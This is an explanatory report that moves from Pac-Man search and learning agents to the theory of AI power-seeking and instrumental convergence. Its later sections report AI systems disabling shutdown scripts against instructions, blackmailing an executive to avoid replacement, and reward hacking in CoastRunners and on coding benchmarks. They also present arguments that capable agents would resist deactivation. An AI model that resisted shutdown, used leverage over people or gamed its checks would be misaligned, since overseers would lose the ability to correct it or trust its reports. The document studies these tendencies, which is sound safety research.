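The simplest approach is to score each legal move and take the one that scores highest. ReflexAgent, the starter agent in Stanford's *Pac-Man, now with ghosts*, an assignment that uses DeNero and Klein's software, works this way. Despite its name, it compares its options, unlike GoWestAgent.

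An agent that rates each move by the game's score just after Pac-Man moves, before the ghosts move, will step onto a pellet beside a ghost. The pellet brings 9 points immediately, and the 500-point loss comes only when the ghost moves. In an empty corridor every move scores −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. Stanford warns students that its starter agent plays poorly even in simple mazes.

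### Minimax

Minimax searches further ahead, on the assumption that the ghosts always reply with the move that is worst for Pac-Man. The program lists Pac-Man's moves, then the first ghost's replies to each, then the second ghost's, and so on. It scores every position at the end of this tree of moves and works backwards, taking the highest score on Pac-Man's turns and the lowest on the ghosts' turns.

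Call one move by Pac-Man and one by each ghost a round, and let d be the number of rounds left to search. The value V(s, d) of a position s is then as follows, using the first row that applies:

| Position | V(s, d) |
|---|---|
| The game is over | Utility(s) |
| d = 0 | Eval(s) |
| Pac-Man's turn | max over a of V(Succ(s, a), d) |
| A ghost's turn, with other ghosts still to move | min over a of V(Succ(s, a), d) |
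| The last ghost's turn | min over a of V(Succ(s, a), d − 1) |

Succ(s, a) is the position that follows from move a. Eval is an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is when the program can't search to the end of the game. Pac-Man makes the move with the highest value, the ghosts move, and the program starts a new search.

The tree grows quickly. If Pac-Man and two ghosts each have three legal moves, every round multiplies the number of positions by 27, so four rounds lead to 531,441. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that can't affect the choice. Suppose going right guarantees Pac-Man −1, and the program has found one ghost reply to going left that leaves him with −491. The program can ignore the other replies, because left is already worse. Pruning doesn't change the value of the best move. According to James Madison University's *Project 3*, a handout for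 a similar assignment, a three-round search with pruning may run as fast as a two-round search without it.

### Expectimax

Minimax is too pessimistic if the ghosts aren't trying to catch Pac-Man. Expectimax uses the same tree but replaces the minimum on a ghost's turn with an average, weighted by the probability of each move. In an example from Zhu, a ghost's three moves lead to values of 8, 24 and −12, with probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Their weighted average is 4 + 8 − 2 = 10, whereas minimax would use −12.

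The probabilities can represent any belief about the ghosts. Suppose a ghost makes its best move 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If it has two legal moves, the better one has a probability of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. To find the better move, the program has to simulate the ghost's own search, which can be very slow.

Zhu reports results from five games for each pairing of a Pac-Man program with a type of ghost. The adversarial ghost used a two-round search to hunt Pac-Man.

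| Pac-Man's program | Adversarial ghost | Random ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 5 wins, average score 483 | 5 wins, average score 493 |
| Expectimax | 1 win, average score −303 | 5 wins, average score 503 |

Pac-Man's average score fell by only 10 points when it expected the worst from a ghost that moved randomly, but by 786 points when it expected random moves from a ghost that hunted it, and it lost four of those five games. Five games is a small sample, but the 786-point drop is hard to attribute to luck. Pessimism is not always the less harmful error, though, as one small maze in the software shows.

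### Trapped Pac-Man

In this maze, called trappedClassic, Pac-Man starts in a corridor. A ghost two squares to his east is in a dead end and can only move towards him. To the west, the corridor turns a corner and leads back to four pellets, with a second ghost in the bend. If the second ghost's first move is into Pac-Man's corridor, the two ghosts close in from both sides. Otherwise it moves away towards the pellets, and Pac-Man can follow it around the bend and eat all four before it comes back.

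| What Pac-Man does | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the ghost to the east | Dies on the first move | −1 − 500 = −501 |
| Goes west, and the second ghost comes towards him | Dies on the second move | −2 − 500 = −502 |
| Goes west, and the second ghost goes away | Wins in eight moves | 40 − 8 + 500 = 532 |

Minimax assumes that the second ghost will move towards Pac-Man. Going west is then worth −502 and charging the nearest ghost is worth −501, so Pac-Man runs straight into the ghost because that scores one point higher. According to James Madison University, the minimax agent with pruning always loses here.

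Expectimax treats the second ghost as equally likely to go either way. Going west is worth 0.5 × 532 + 0.5 × (−502) = 15, so Pac-Man tries to escape, and he wins about half the time. The program makes the right decision even with a three-round search, which stops before he reaches the pellets. The branch where he escapes then counts as −3 instead of 532, and going west is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−502) = −252.5, which is still much better than −501.

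If p is the chance of escaping, going west is better when

532p − 502(1 − p) > −501

which simplifies to 1,034p > 1. Pac-Man should therefore try to escape whenever his chance of success exceeds 1 in 1,034. Even if the second ghost picked the deadly direction 90% of the time, like the ghost in the earlier example, going west would be worth 0.1 × 532 + 0.9 × (−502) = −398.6, about 100 points better than charging.

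Both programs have the same options and the same score, and differ only in their beliefs about the ghosts. That difference is enough to make one program try to escape while the other appears to kill itself. Someone who watched the minimax agent without knowing its assumptions might well conclude that it scored death highly.

### Where the search stops

The default evaluation function in both handouts is the game's current score. For the starting position in one of the larger mazes, Stanford's handout gives minimax values of 9, 18, 27 and 36 for searches of one, two, three and four rounds. The value rises by 9 with each round because Pac-Man can eat a pellet on every move and the ghosts are too far away to interfere.

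In a smaller maze, minimaxClassic, both handouts give values of 9, 8, 7 and −492 for searches of one, two, three and four rounds. The first three are Pac-Man's score if he eats one pellet and survives, losing a point per move. The four-round search finds that perfect ghosts could trap him whatever he does. His best result is then to eat the pellet and die on the second move, for 10 − 2 − 500 = −492.

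The minimax agent nevertheless won 665 of 1,000 games in this maze at James Madison, and just under half at Stanford. The value of −492 is only what Pac-Man can guarantee against ghosts that play perfectly. The actual ghosts move at random and often miss the moves that would trap him. After each miss, the next search finds a way out. If Stanford also ran many games, the gap between the two win rates is too large to be luck, which would move a result from 1,000 games by only about three percentage points. The programs may differ in some detail, such as how they choose between moves with equal values.

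Ties like these also explain why Pac-Man may hover right beside a pellet without eating it. According to both handouts, this can happen on larger boards, where he rarely dies but is bad at winning. Suppose one pellet is next to him, no other is within reach, and the program searches two rounds ahead. He ends up with 10 − 2 = 8 points whether he eats the pellet now and then makes any other move, or waits and eats it on the second move. The program may therefore wait, and on the next turn it faces the same tie. Eating now would give Pac-Man a head start towards the next pellet, but the current score doesn't include that advantage.

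A better evaluation function accounts for Pac-Man's head start towards the next pellet, for example by subtracting the distance to the nearest remaining pellet from the score. If the next pellet is five squares beyond the first, eating now and then stepping towards the next one gives 8 − 4 = 4, while waiting and then eating gives 8 − 5 = 3, so Pac-Man eats now. But he would still stop beside the first pellet if the next one were far enough away, as he would with the distance-based hint reward.

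As with utilities, minimax only needs these estimates to rank positions correctly, while expectimax also needs the gaps between them to be about right.

### Q-learning

Minimax and expectimax both need a model that predicts what follows from each move. Q-learning doesn't. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards, and it corrects the estimate after every step:

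Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is the gap between the action's value as estimated from this step and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the update closes.

Suppose the estimate for going left at the junction is 20, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Pac-Man goes left and eats the pellet, for a reward of 9, and the best estimate in his new state is 50. The reward plus the discounted best estimate is 9 + 0.9 × 50 = 54, which is 34 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × 34 = 23.4.

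If a ghost kills him there on the next visit, that step gives a value of −491 and the estimate falls to about −28. Over many visits, the estimate comes to reflect how often the ghost turns up, although nobody gave the program a probability of 0.1. The drawback is that Pac-Man has to die many times for the program to learn this.

Pac-Man also has to try moves that look bad. In *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies*, Sledge and Príncipe (2017) point out that a learner that has found ghosts to be deadly may never discover that it can safely chase them after eating a capsule. They trained agents with a setting that controls how readily they take such risks. At low values, the agents only cleared pellets and avoided ghosts, while at high values they learned to lure ghosts towards a capsule before eating it.

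### Learning systems for Pac-Man and Ms. Pac-Man

Basic Q-learning stores one number for every action in every state, and full-scale Pac-Man has far too many states for that. Szita and Lőrincz, in *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, estimate that it has about 10⁷⁰. Their program, from the mid-2000s, instead learned a short list of rules that switched ready-made behaviours on and off, such as "go towards the nearest dot" or "go away from the nearest ghost". Each rule had a priority in case two behaviours conflicted.

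To learn the list, the program drew several hundred random lists, played three games with each, kept the best 5% and made the rules in those lists more likely in the next draw. The ghosts headed straight for Pac-Man 80% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

| Player | Average score on the first level |
|---|---|
| Ten rules picked at random from 40 written by hand | 257 |
| Full list written by hand | 5,670 |
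| Learned from randomly generated rules | 6,312 |
| Learned from the 40 written by hand | 7,636 |
| Five people with some experience of such games | 8,064 |
| Maximum possible | 13,900 |

One rule in the handwritten list made Pac-Man keep going in the same direction if all directions were equally good. Szita and Lőrincz found it surprisingly effective. It breaks the same kind of tie that leaves a minimax agent hovering beside a pellet.

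The learned lists fell short of the maximum mainly because Pac-Man rarely caught all four ghosts after eating a capsule. The fourth ghost is worth 1,600 points, so a player that always misses it can score at most 7,500. Catching all four requires luring them close together first, but none of the program's observations showed how far apart they were.

Later systems replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network that estimates them. On Ms. Pac-Man, a sequel with four mazes and less predictable ghosts, the first well-known network of this kind scored 2,311, compared with 308 for random moves and 15,693 for a human player. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) argued that the main difficulty was the value function, which depends on every pellet and ghost at once. They thought reading the screen was less of a problem because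 an existing method did hardly any better when they gave it the positions of all the objects.

The program split the score among separate learners, one for each pellet, fruit and ghost. Each learner estimated the value of Pac-Man's moves for its object alone, and the program chose the move with the highest total. It used close to 1,800 value functions with about 1,000 states each, small enough to store in ordinary tables. The program scored 25,304, compared with 6,673 for the best earlier system.

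Each of those small functions estimated how soon Pac-Man would reach one spot in the maze if he moved at random. Because players don't move at random, the total isn't the true value of a move. Van Seijen and colleagues found that choosing the move with the highest total still produced good play, because a nearby target gets a higher value than a distant one even under random moves.

Adding the values together caused another problem when only a few pellets remained. The designers had given contact with a ghost a value of −1,000, which the small total for the remaining pellets could not outweigh, so Pac-Man kept away from danger instead of finishing the level. As the program learned more about ghosts, its scores got worse. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the total for everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, however many pellets were left, and changing the ghost value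 to −10.

Another version memorised its moves whenever it finished a level without dying and replayed them when the same level came up again. It reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. Replaying moves worked because the game starts the same way every time, and the memorised moves would be useless in a new maze.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose models had trouble with arcade games until recently. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man. The models saw screenshots and had 100 actions per task, and the game paused while they thought. Each model completed between one and four of the 35 arcade tasks (2.9% to 11.4%), while a person who had never played the games completed 45.7%. Across all genres, the best model completed 21.2% of tasks and the novice 55.3%.

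The human figures come from only two people, a novice and an expert. The study appeared in April 2026, before most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and its models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are now out of date.

Training on Pac-Man itself makes a large difference even to a small model. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, to read a text description of the maze and answer with a direction. The model began with tiny mazes that had one ghost and nine pellets and worked up to mazes with four ghosts and 118 pellets. In 96 games on eight mazes of the final size that it hadn't trained on, it cleared none before training and 78 (81.25%) afterward.

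The skill didn't carry over to larger mazes with 192 pellets, where two versions of the trained model each cleared 0 of 96. The training was probably limited in part by how it assigned credit. Q-learning corrects its estimate for each move separately, but Wang and colleagues' method compared whole games that began from the same position and gave every move in a game the same credit, so a blunder in a game that turned out well became more likely.

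Other systems give the model less to work out. Jev is a "decision model", which picks from a list of choices instead of writing text. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev finished the game in under a week, with advice from the language model Claude Opus 5 when it got stuck. In Opper AI's *jevman*, a Pac-Man benchmark for such models, the model chooses a direction only at junctions. At each one, the game sends the layout of the maze and the model has two seconds to return a direction, with odds if it can provide them.

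The second part of Wang and colleagues' study measures how much this kind of help matters. A program around the model used the game's internal data to propose routes for collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts or chasing scared ones. It also checked the routes for danger, for instance by searching up to four moves beyond a nearby pellet for a way out. The model looked at a screenshot and picked a route. On one fixed map, with three extra lives, the original model and a basic version of the program cleared 26.6% of games. After the researchers improved the program and trained the model to read the screen, the two cleared 96.9%.

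Much of that gain came from the program around the trained model. With the model unchanged, better safety checks and a rule that Pac-Man should finish a route unless it became unsafe raised the number of games cleared from 40 to 62 out of 64 (96.9%). Without extra lives, the same changes raised it from 7 to 27. The program lists the options and does most of the looking ahead, so the 96.9% measures the model and the program together, on a map that never changed.

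The program's choices also depended on the information it had about the ghosts. A version using only screenshots and public feedback often had a ghost's position but not its heading. In 292 of 431 recorded positions, this version rejected all the moves it tested because it classified them as unsafe. When the researchers supplied the missing headings, that number fell to 92. As in the trapped maze, the options and rules were the same, but better information about the ghosts led the program to accept moves it had previously rejected as too dangerous.

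With enough training, a model of the same size can manage without a list of routes. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent built on the same Qwen3.5-9B and trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. In December 2026 its developers reported that it had finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, using only the pixels on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The average player takes about 27.3 hours.

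## Why many different scores favour staying alive and keeping options open

So far, we have needed to know Pac-Man's score to predict his next move, but sometimes his options alone are enough for a good guess. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a position where a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he can finish at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he cares only about which of these three outcomes he gets, and all we know is that he gives them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

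| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Death is best in two of the six orders, and staying alive is best in the other four. If we take an order in which death is best and swap death's utility with that of the cherry or the apple, that fruit becomes best. Each order in which going left is best for Pac-Man therefore has two counterparts in which going right is best. With nine fruits on the right instead of two, death would be best in only a tenth of the orders.

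### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach other goals. Eating capsules is an example in Pac-Man, since capsules earn no points but let him eat ghosts. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. The shared goals he listed were surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Later writers added power, which covers most of the list.

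Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims. The first is that having these things would help an agent with almost any goal, and the second is that agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a simple reason why the second doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. To predict what an agent will do, we have to compare the benefit of an instrumental goal with what the agent gives up to pursue it.

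### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea precise for Markov decision processes. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, on average over many possible reward functions, if it played perfectly for each one:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the optimal value of the state and γ is the discount factor, as before. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the state, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step.

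Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a dead end, the agent receives the same reward R at every step, so V\* is R + γR + γ²R + …, or R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so a dead end has a power of 1/2.

If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it will choose whichever state has the higher reward, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers. Both numbers are below x with probability x², so this average is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the agent can visit the neighbouring state but must come straight back, it can get that state's reward only every other step, even when that reward is higher. Its power then falls to about 0.58 for a discount factor close to 1.

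An agent with n lasting choices has power n/(n + 1). Ten choices give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99, so an extra choice adds the most power when the agent has few.

### When more options win

These numbers depend on how we draw the rewards. If only the dead end is rewarded, it has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that hold for most *relabellings* of any reward function. A relabelling reassigns the same rewards among the states, as in the six orders above.

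The main condition is a symmetry. Suppose that, after swapping the names of some states, the agent could do everything by going right that it could do by going left, and that it can't reach either region any other way. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of those same pairs of states makes right better. Each relabelling (a way of assigning the same rewards to different states) that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many relabellings favour right as left. If right also offers something worth doing that has no counterpart on the left, then for at least some reward functions, more relabellings favour right than left.

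Real mazes rarely match so neatly, but the condition is easier to meet if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Any finite route then has no effect on the average, which depends only on where the agent ends up, either in a single state or in a loop of states it repeats forever. If one set of endings contains a relabelled copy of another, most relabellings favour the larger set, whatever routes lead there.

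A dead or switched-off agent has only one ending. In the full game of Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of endings available. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

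The discount factor matters because an agent that cares little about the future gains little from future options. Suppose a square of bare floor separates Pac-Man from two fruits, and every state has an independent random reward. With a discount factor near 0, he compares death only with the bare floor, so he is equally likely to choose either. With a factor near 1, he compares death with the better of the two fruits, so he heads for the fruit two times out of three.

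Optimal agents do not always choose the move that leads to more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to three endings, but the agent can reach two of them more directly through the other state. The agent therefore goes to the more powerful state only when the third ending is the best, which happens one time in three.

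### Agents that do not choose perfectly

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument works even for agents that don't choose perfectly. They consider any procedure that takes an adjustable setting and produces a decision. The setting could be a utility function, or a number from 1 to 6, where 1 leads to death and the others lead to fruit. The procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if some fixed swap turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit. Swapping 1 and 2 does this for the agent whose setting is a number, even though that agent has no utilities. An agent that goes left whatever its setting isn't retargetable.

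Suppose k of the possible settings lead to death, and n swaps each turn all k of them into settings that lead to fruit. If the resulting settings are all different, at least n × k settings lead to fruit, which is at least n times as many as lead to death. In the table above, k and n are both 2, which gives the four orders that favour staying alive.

Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the other rooms look different and contain more items. If there were 5,000 possible screens outside and 100 inside, at least 50 times as many relabellings would favour leaving the first room as would favour staying.

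A learning agent can follow such a reward only if it learns how to leave the first room. DQN, an early method for training neural networks to play Atari games, never does, so changing the rewards makes no difference. A better explorer can reach a sword three rooms away as well as the key in the first room. It may stay in the first room when the key is worth more, but it goes for the sword if the designer swaps the two values.

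Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. They suggest that current agents don't resist their designers because they aren't capable enough, and that more capable agents will tend to seek power. They acknowledge that this prediction is speculative. It holds only if training gives agents goals that vary with the reward settings in roughly the way the theory assumes.

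### What "most" leaves out

These results don't give the probability that a trained agent will avoid death. They count each relabelling once, although AI designers are much more likely to choose some than others because they try to specify good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Suppose Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better option, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes a crime the best option in three-quarters of the ways of assigning the values to the options, but it hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system trained with even moderate success to value human welfare may be very unlikely to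 have the swapped values.

Thorstad seems right that counting reward functions can't replace evidence about training, but the theorems still describe what training has to achieve. If only a small share of reward functions make shutdown acceptable, designers have to arrive at one of those functions, which Turner and colleagues expect to be hard. How hard depends on the training method, which their model doesn't include.

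Turner's confidence in the framework has changed. Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, and put the chance of unaligned AI wiping out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. But on TurnTrout, a personal website, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and prefers the work on retargetability, which might apply to realistic agents. Turner also argues that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward.

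The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every action except going down leads to death. If we attach random rewards to the five actions, going down is best only one time in five. If we attach the rewards to the resulting situations instead, most ways of reassigning them favour going down, because the player can reach many of those situations only by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider the version with rewards for outcomes more practically useful and more worrying.

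Even outcomes can be divided in several ways. Suppose the "game over" screen came in eight colours and Pac-Man could choose one as he died. There would be eight ways to be dead and two fruits, so dying would be best in 80% of relabellings. Thorstad makes this point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers would seem to be able to make AI systems safe by telling them about it.

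A defender could answer that a sensible agent wouldn't care about the colour of the screen or which sheep it was counting. That is plausible, and so is the claim that being alive allows more differences that matter than being dead. But the prediction then depends on a judgement about which differences the agent is likely to care about, as well as on the options themselves.

### Random goals and later choices

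Gallow examines the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Every way the world could turn out gets a random score, independent of the others. Each score is drawn with the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Gallow proves that in any single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

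This is consistent with the Pac-Man table, because Pac-Man chooses twice. Suppose a coin flip decides which fruit he gets instead. Going right is then worth the average of the cherry and the apple. Of the six orders, two favour going left, two favour going right and two are ties. Having two fruits on the right helps only if Pac-Man can pick the one he prefers. When he can, he has three plans (die, get the cherry or get the apple), and two begin with going right. Gallow accepts this kind of bias, towards choices that allow more choices later.

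Gallow also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. An option that leads to one known world could be anything from excellent to terrible for an agent with random desires. An option that leads to four worlds with equal probability averages their scores, which halves the typical distance from the mean. When there are three or more options, one whose value varies widely is more likely to be the best. In Gallow's example with three options, the agent chooses the most variable option about 38% of the time, the next 33% and the least variable 29%.

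The second bias, towards leaving less to chance, doesn't clearly favour survival. If Sia would have large and unpredictable effects on the world, staying alive leaves more to chance than dying does. Having more choices later can also make the future less predictable, so the two biases can conflict. When a reader raised such a case, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The assumption that the scores are independent is also questionable, since an agent that likes one world will probably like similar ones. If Pac-Man always valued the cherry and the apple equally, the second fruit wouldn't make going right any more likely to be best, and going right would be best only half the time. The bias towards survival is therefore strongest when the agent's possible futures differ in ways that matter to it.

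Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis by comparing the lotteries an agent could bring about from each position, instead of counting outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If Pac-Man could go right and still turn round and walk into the ghost without penalty, going right would be at least as good as going left in all six orders. Likewise, staying alive is at least as good as dying if a living agent can do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead.

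Resources that raise the chance of success at any goal, such as money or computing power, give an even larger advantage. If they make the agent better able to bring about every outcome, an agent with any preferences will want them and accept at least a small risk to get them. But Tarsney notes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything that another does.

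No general ranking by power can settle these trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
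| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent its one bad outcome, so it prefers position A. An agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote its one good outcome, so it prefers position B. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose until we know which kind it is. Tarsney proves that this problem affects every possible ranking of positions by power.

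### How much power an agent would seek

An AI system could want to stay switched on without wanting to take over the world. Thorstad notes that people find money useful for almost everything they do, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one must show both that power would be useful to them and that they would want it more than everything they would destroy to get it.

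An agent that wants to save whales has a reason to avoid shutdown, and so does one that wants to help people, so having that reason doesn't settle whether an agent would be dangerous. Thorstad treats resistance to shutdown as an answer to a later question, whether people could stop a dangerous agent once they had one. Gallow adds that removing humanity might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

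One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could gain control only by taking it from the others.

Tarsney allows an important exception to the limits on prediction for absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so no agent would prefer any other position. A good chance of *nearly* absolute power would also tempt most agents, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try for it. The thesis therefore applies more strongly to a system that could overpower everyone than to one among many competitors.

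*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow in another way. It argues that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, and derives this from premises about the agent's continued operation instead of from random goals. It concedes that the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and so doesn't predict what the agent will do. Similarly, the pellet at the original junction gave Pac-Man an incentive to go left, but going right was still the better move.

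### Keeping the same goals

Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals, since an agent that stops wanting something usually becomes less likely to bring it about. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. An agent can do this for as long as it has a goal, and it no longer needs to once it has abandoned the goal. They conclude that giving up the goal never makes the agent irrational.

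Suppose Pac-Man could eat a pill that made him want only to stand still. He expects to score 300 more points if he keeps playing without the pill, but if he eats it he will stand still and lose a point per move. An agent that scores both futures with its *present* utility function will refuse the pill. The timing problem may show that a rational agent doesn't have to judge its future this way, but all the agents in this report so far do.

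A reply quoted with Southan's online post about the paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that developers will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, because people do roughly the same and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. If so, the systems would protect their goals even though rationality alone doesn't require it. Gallow's model, which assumes that agents follow standard expected utility theory, also finds that they are biased towards keeping their desires.

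### Experiments on self-preservation

Researchers have begun to test whether language models show these tendencies. *InstrumentalEval* has test questions in six categories based on the classic instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to saved versions of the open model OLMo-3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it shows such a goal, and a cutoff of 0.5 determines which answers count towards the overall rate. The test measures what a model writes, so a high rate could come from a model that describes how an AI might seize resources but would never do it. The rate also depends on the judging model and the cutoff.

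In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had models work through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model saw a notice that the computer was about to shut down, which would stop it from finishing. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told not to interfere. In some versions of the experiment, the rate reached 97%.

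Nobody had asked the models to protect themselves, so this looks like an instrumental goal. But their instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a version of the experiment in 2025 and found that the resistance disappeared when it was clear from the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models they tested were trying to finish their work, not to survive for its own sake. The goal of finishing the work still gives a model a reason to stay on, and the Palisade experiments show that a model can act on that reason when its instructions are ambiguous.

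Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The models chose this harmful act without anyone suggesting it, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about priorities.

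However, the researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler ways to avoid replacement, so the rates don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The models may also have recognised that the story was contrived and played the part it seemed to call for. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. We would expect the opposite if the model blackmailed people only because it thought the story was fictional.

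## Checking and repairing a score that rewards the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

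The points were a proxy score, a measurable substitute for what the designer wants. Reward hacking is when an agent raises its proxy score without achieving what the designer wants. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a badly designed hint reward, like the one that kept Pac-Man stepping back and forth beside a pellet.

### Finding the faulty part

Strange behaviour doesn't always mean that the score is wrong. A simple check is to compare the agent's score with what the intended behaviour would have scored. Circling scored more than racing, so a better agent would only have circled more skilfully. The designer of such an agent has to change the score or limit how the agent acts on it.

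If the intended behaviour scores higher than what the agent did, the fault is not in the score. In the trapped maze, for example, trying to escape would have scored more on average than charging a ghost, but Pac-Man wrongly assumed that the ghosts would play perfectly. At the junction, "right" was the best move and would also have scored higher, but it was missing from his list of options.

The check only helps if somebody notices the behaviour, and the proxy score can't reveal it. Often the proxy and the true value rise together at first, then the true value collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Designers therefore need a second measure that the agent isn't trying to raise. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while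 hidden tests check the same features in combination. The gap between the two pass rates measures reward hacking. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, and they were larger for smaller models. Some of the gap may come from ordinary bugs rather than reward hacking, because a program can handle every feature separately and still fail when they interact.

### When a proxy is safe

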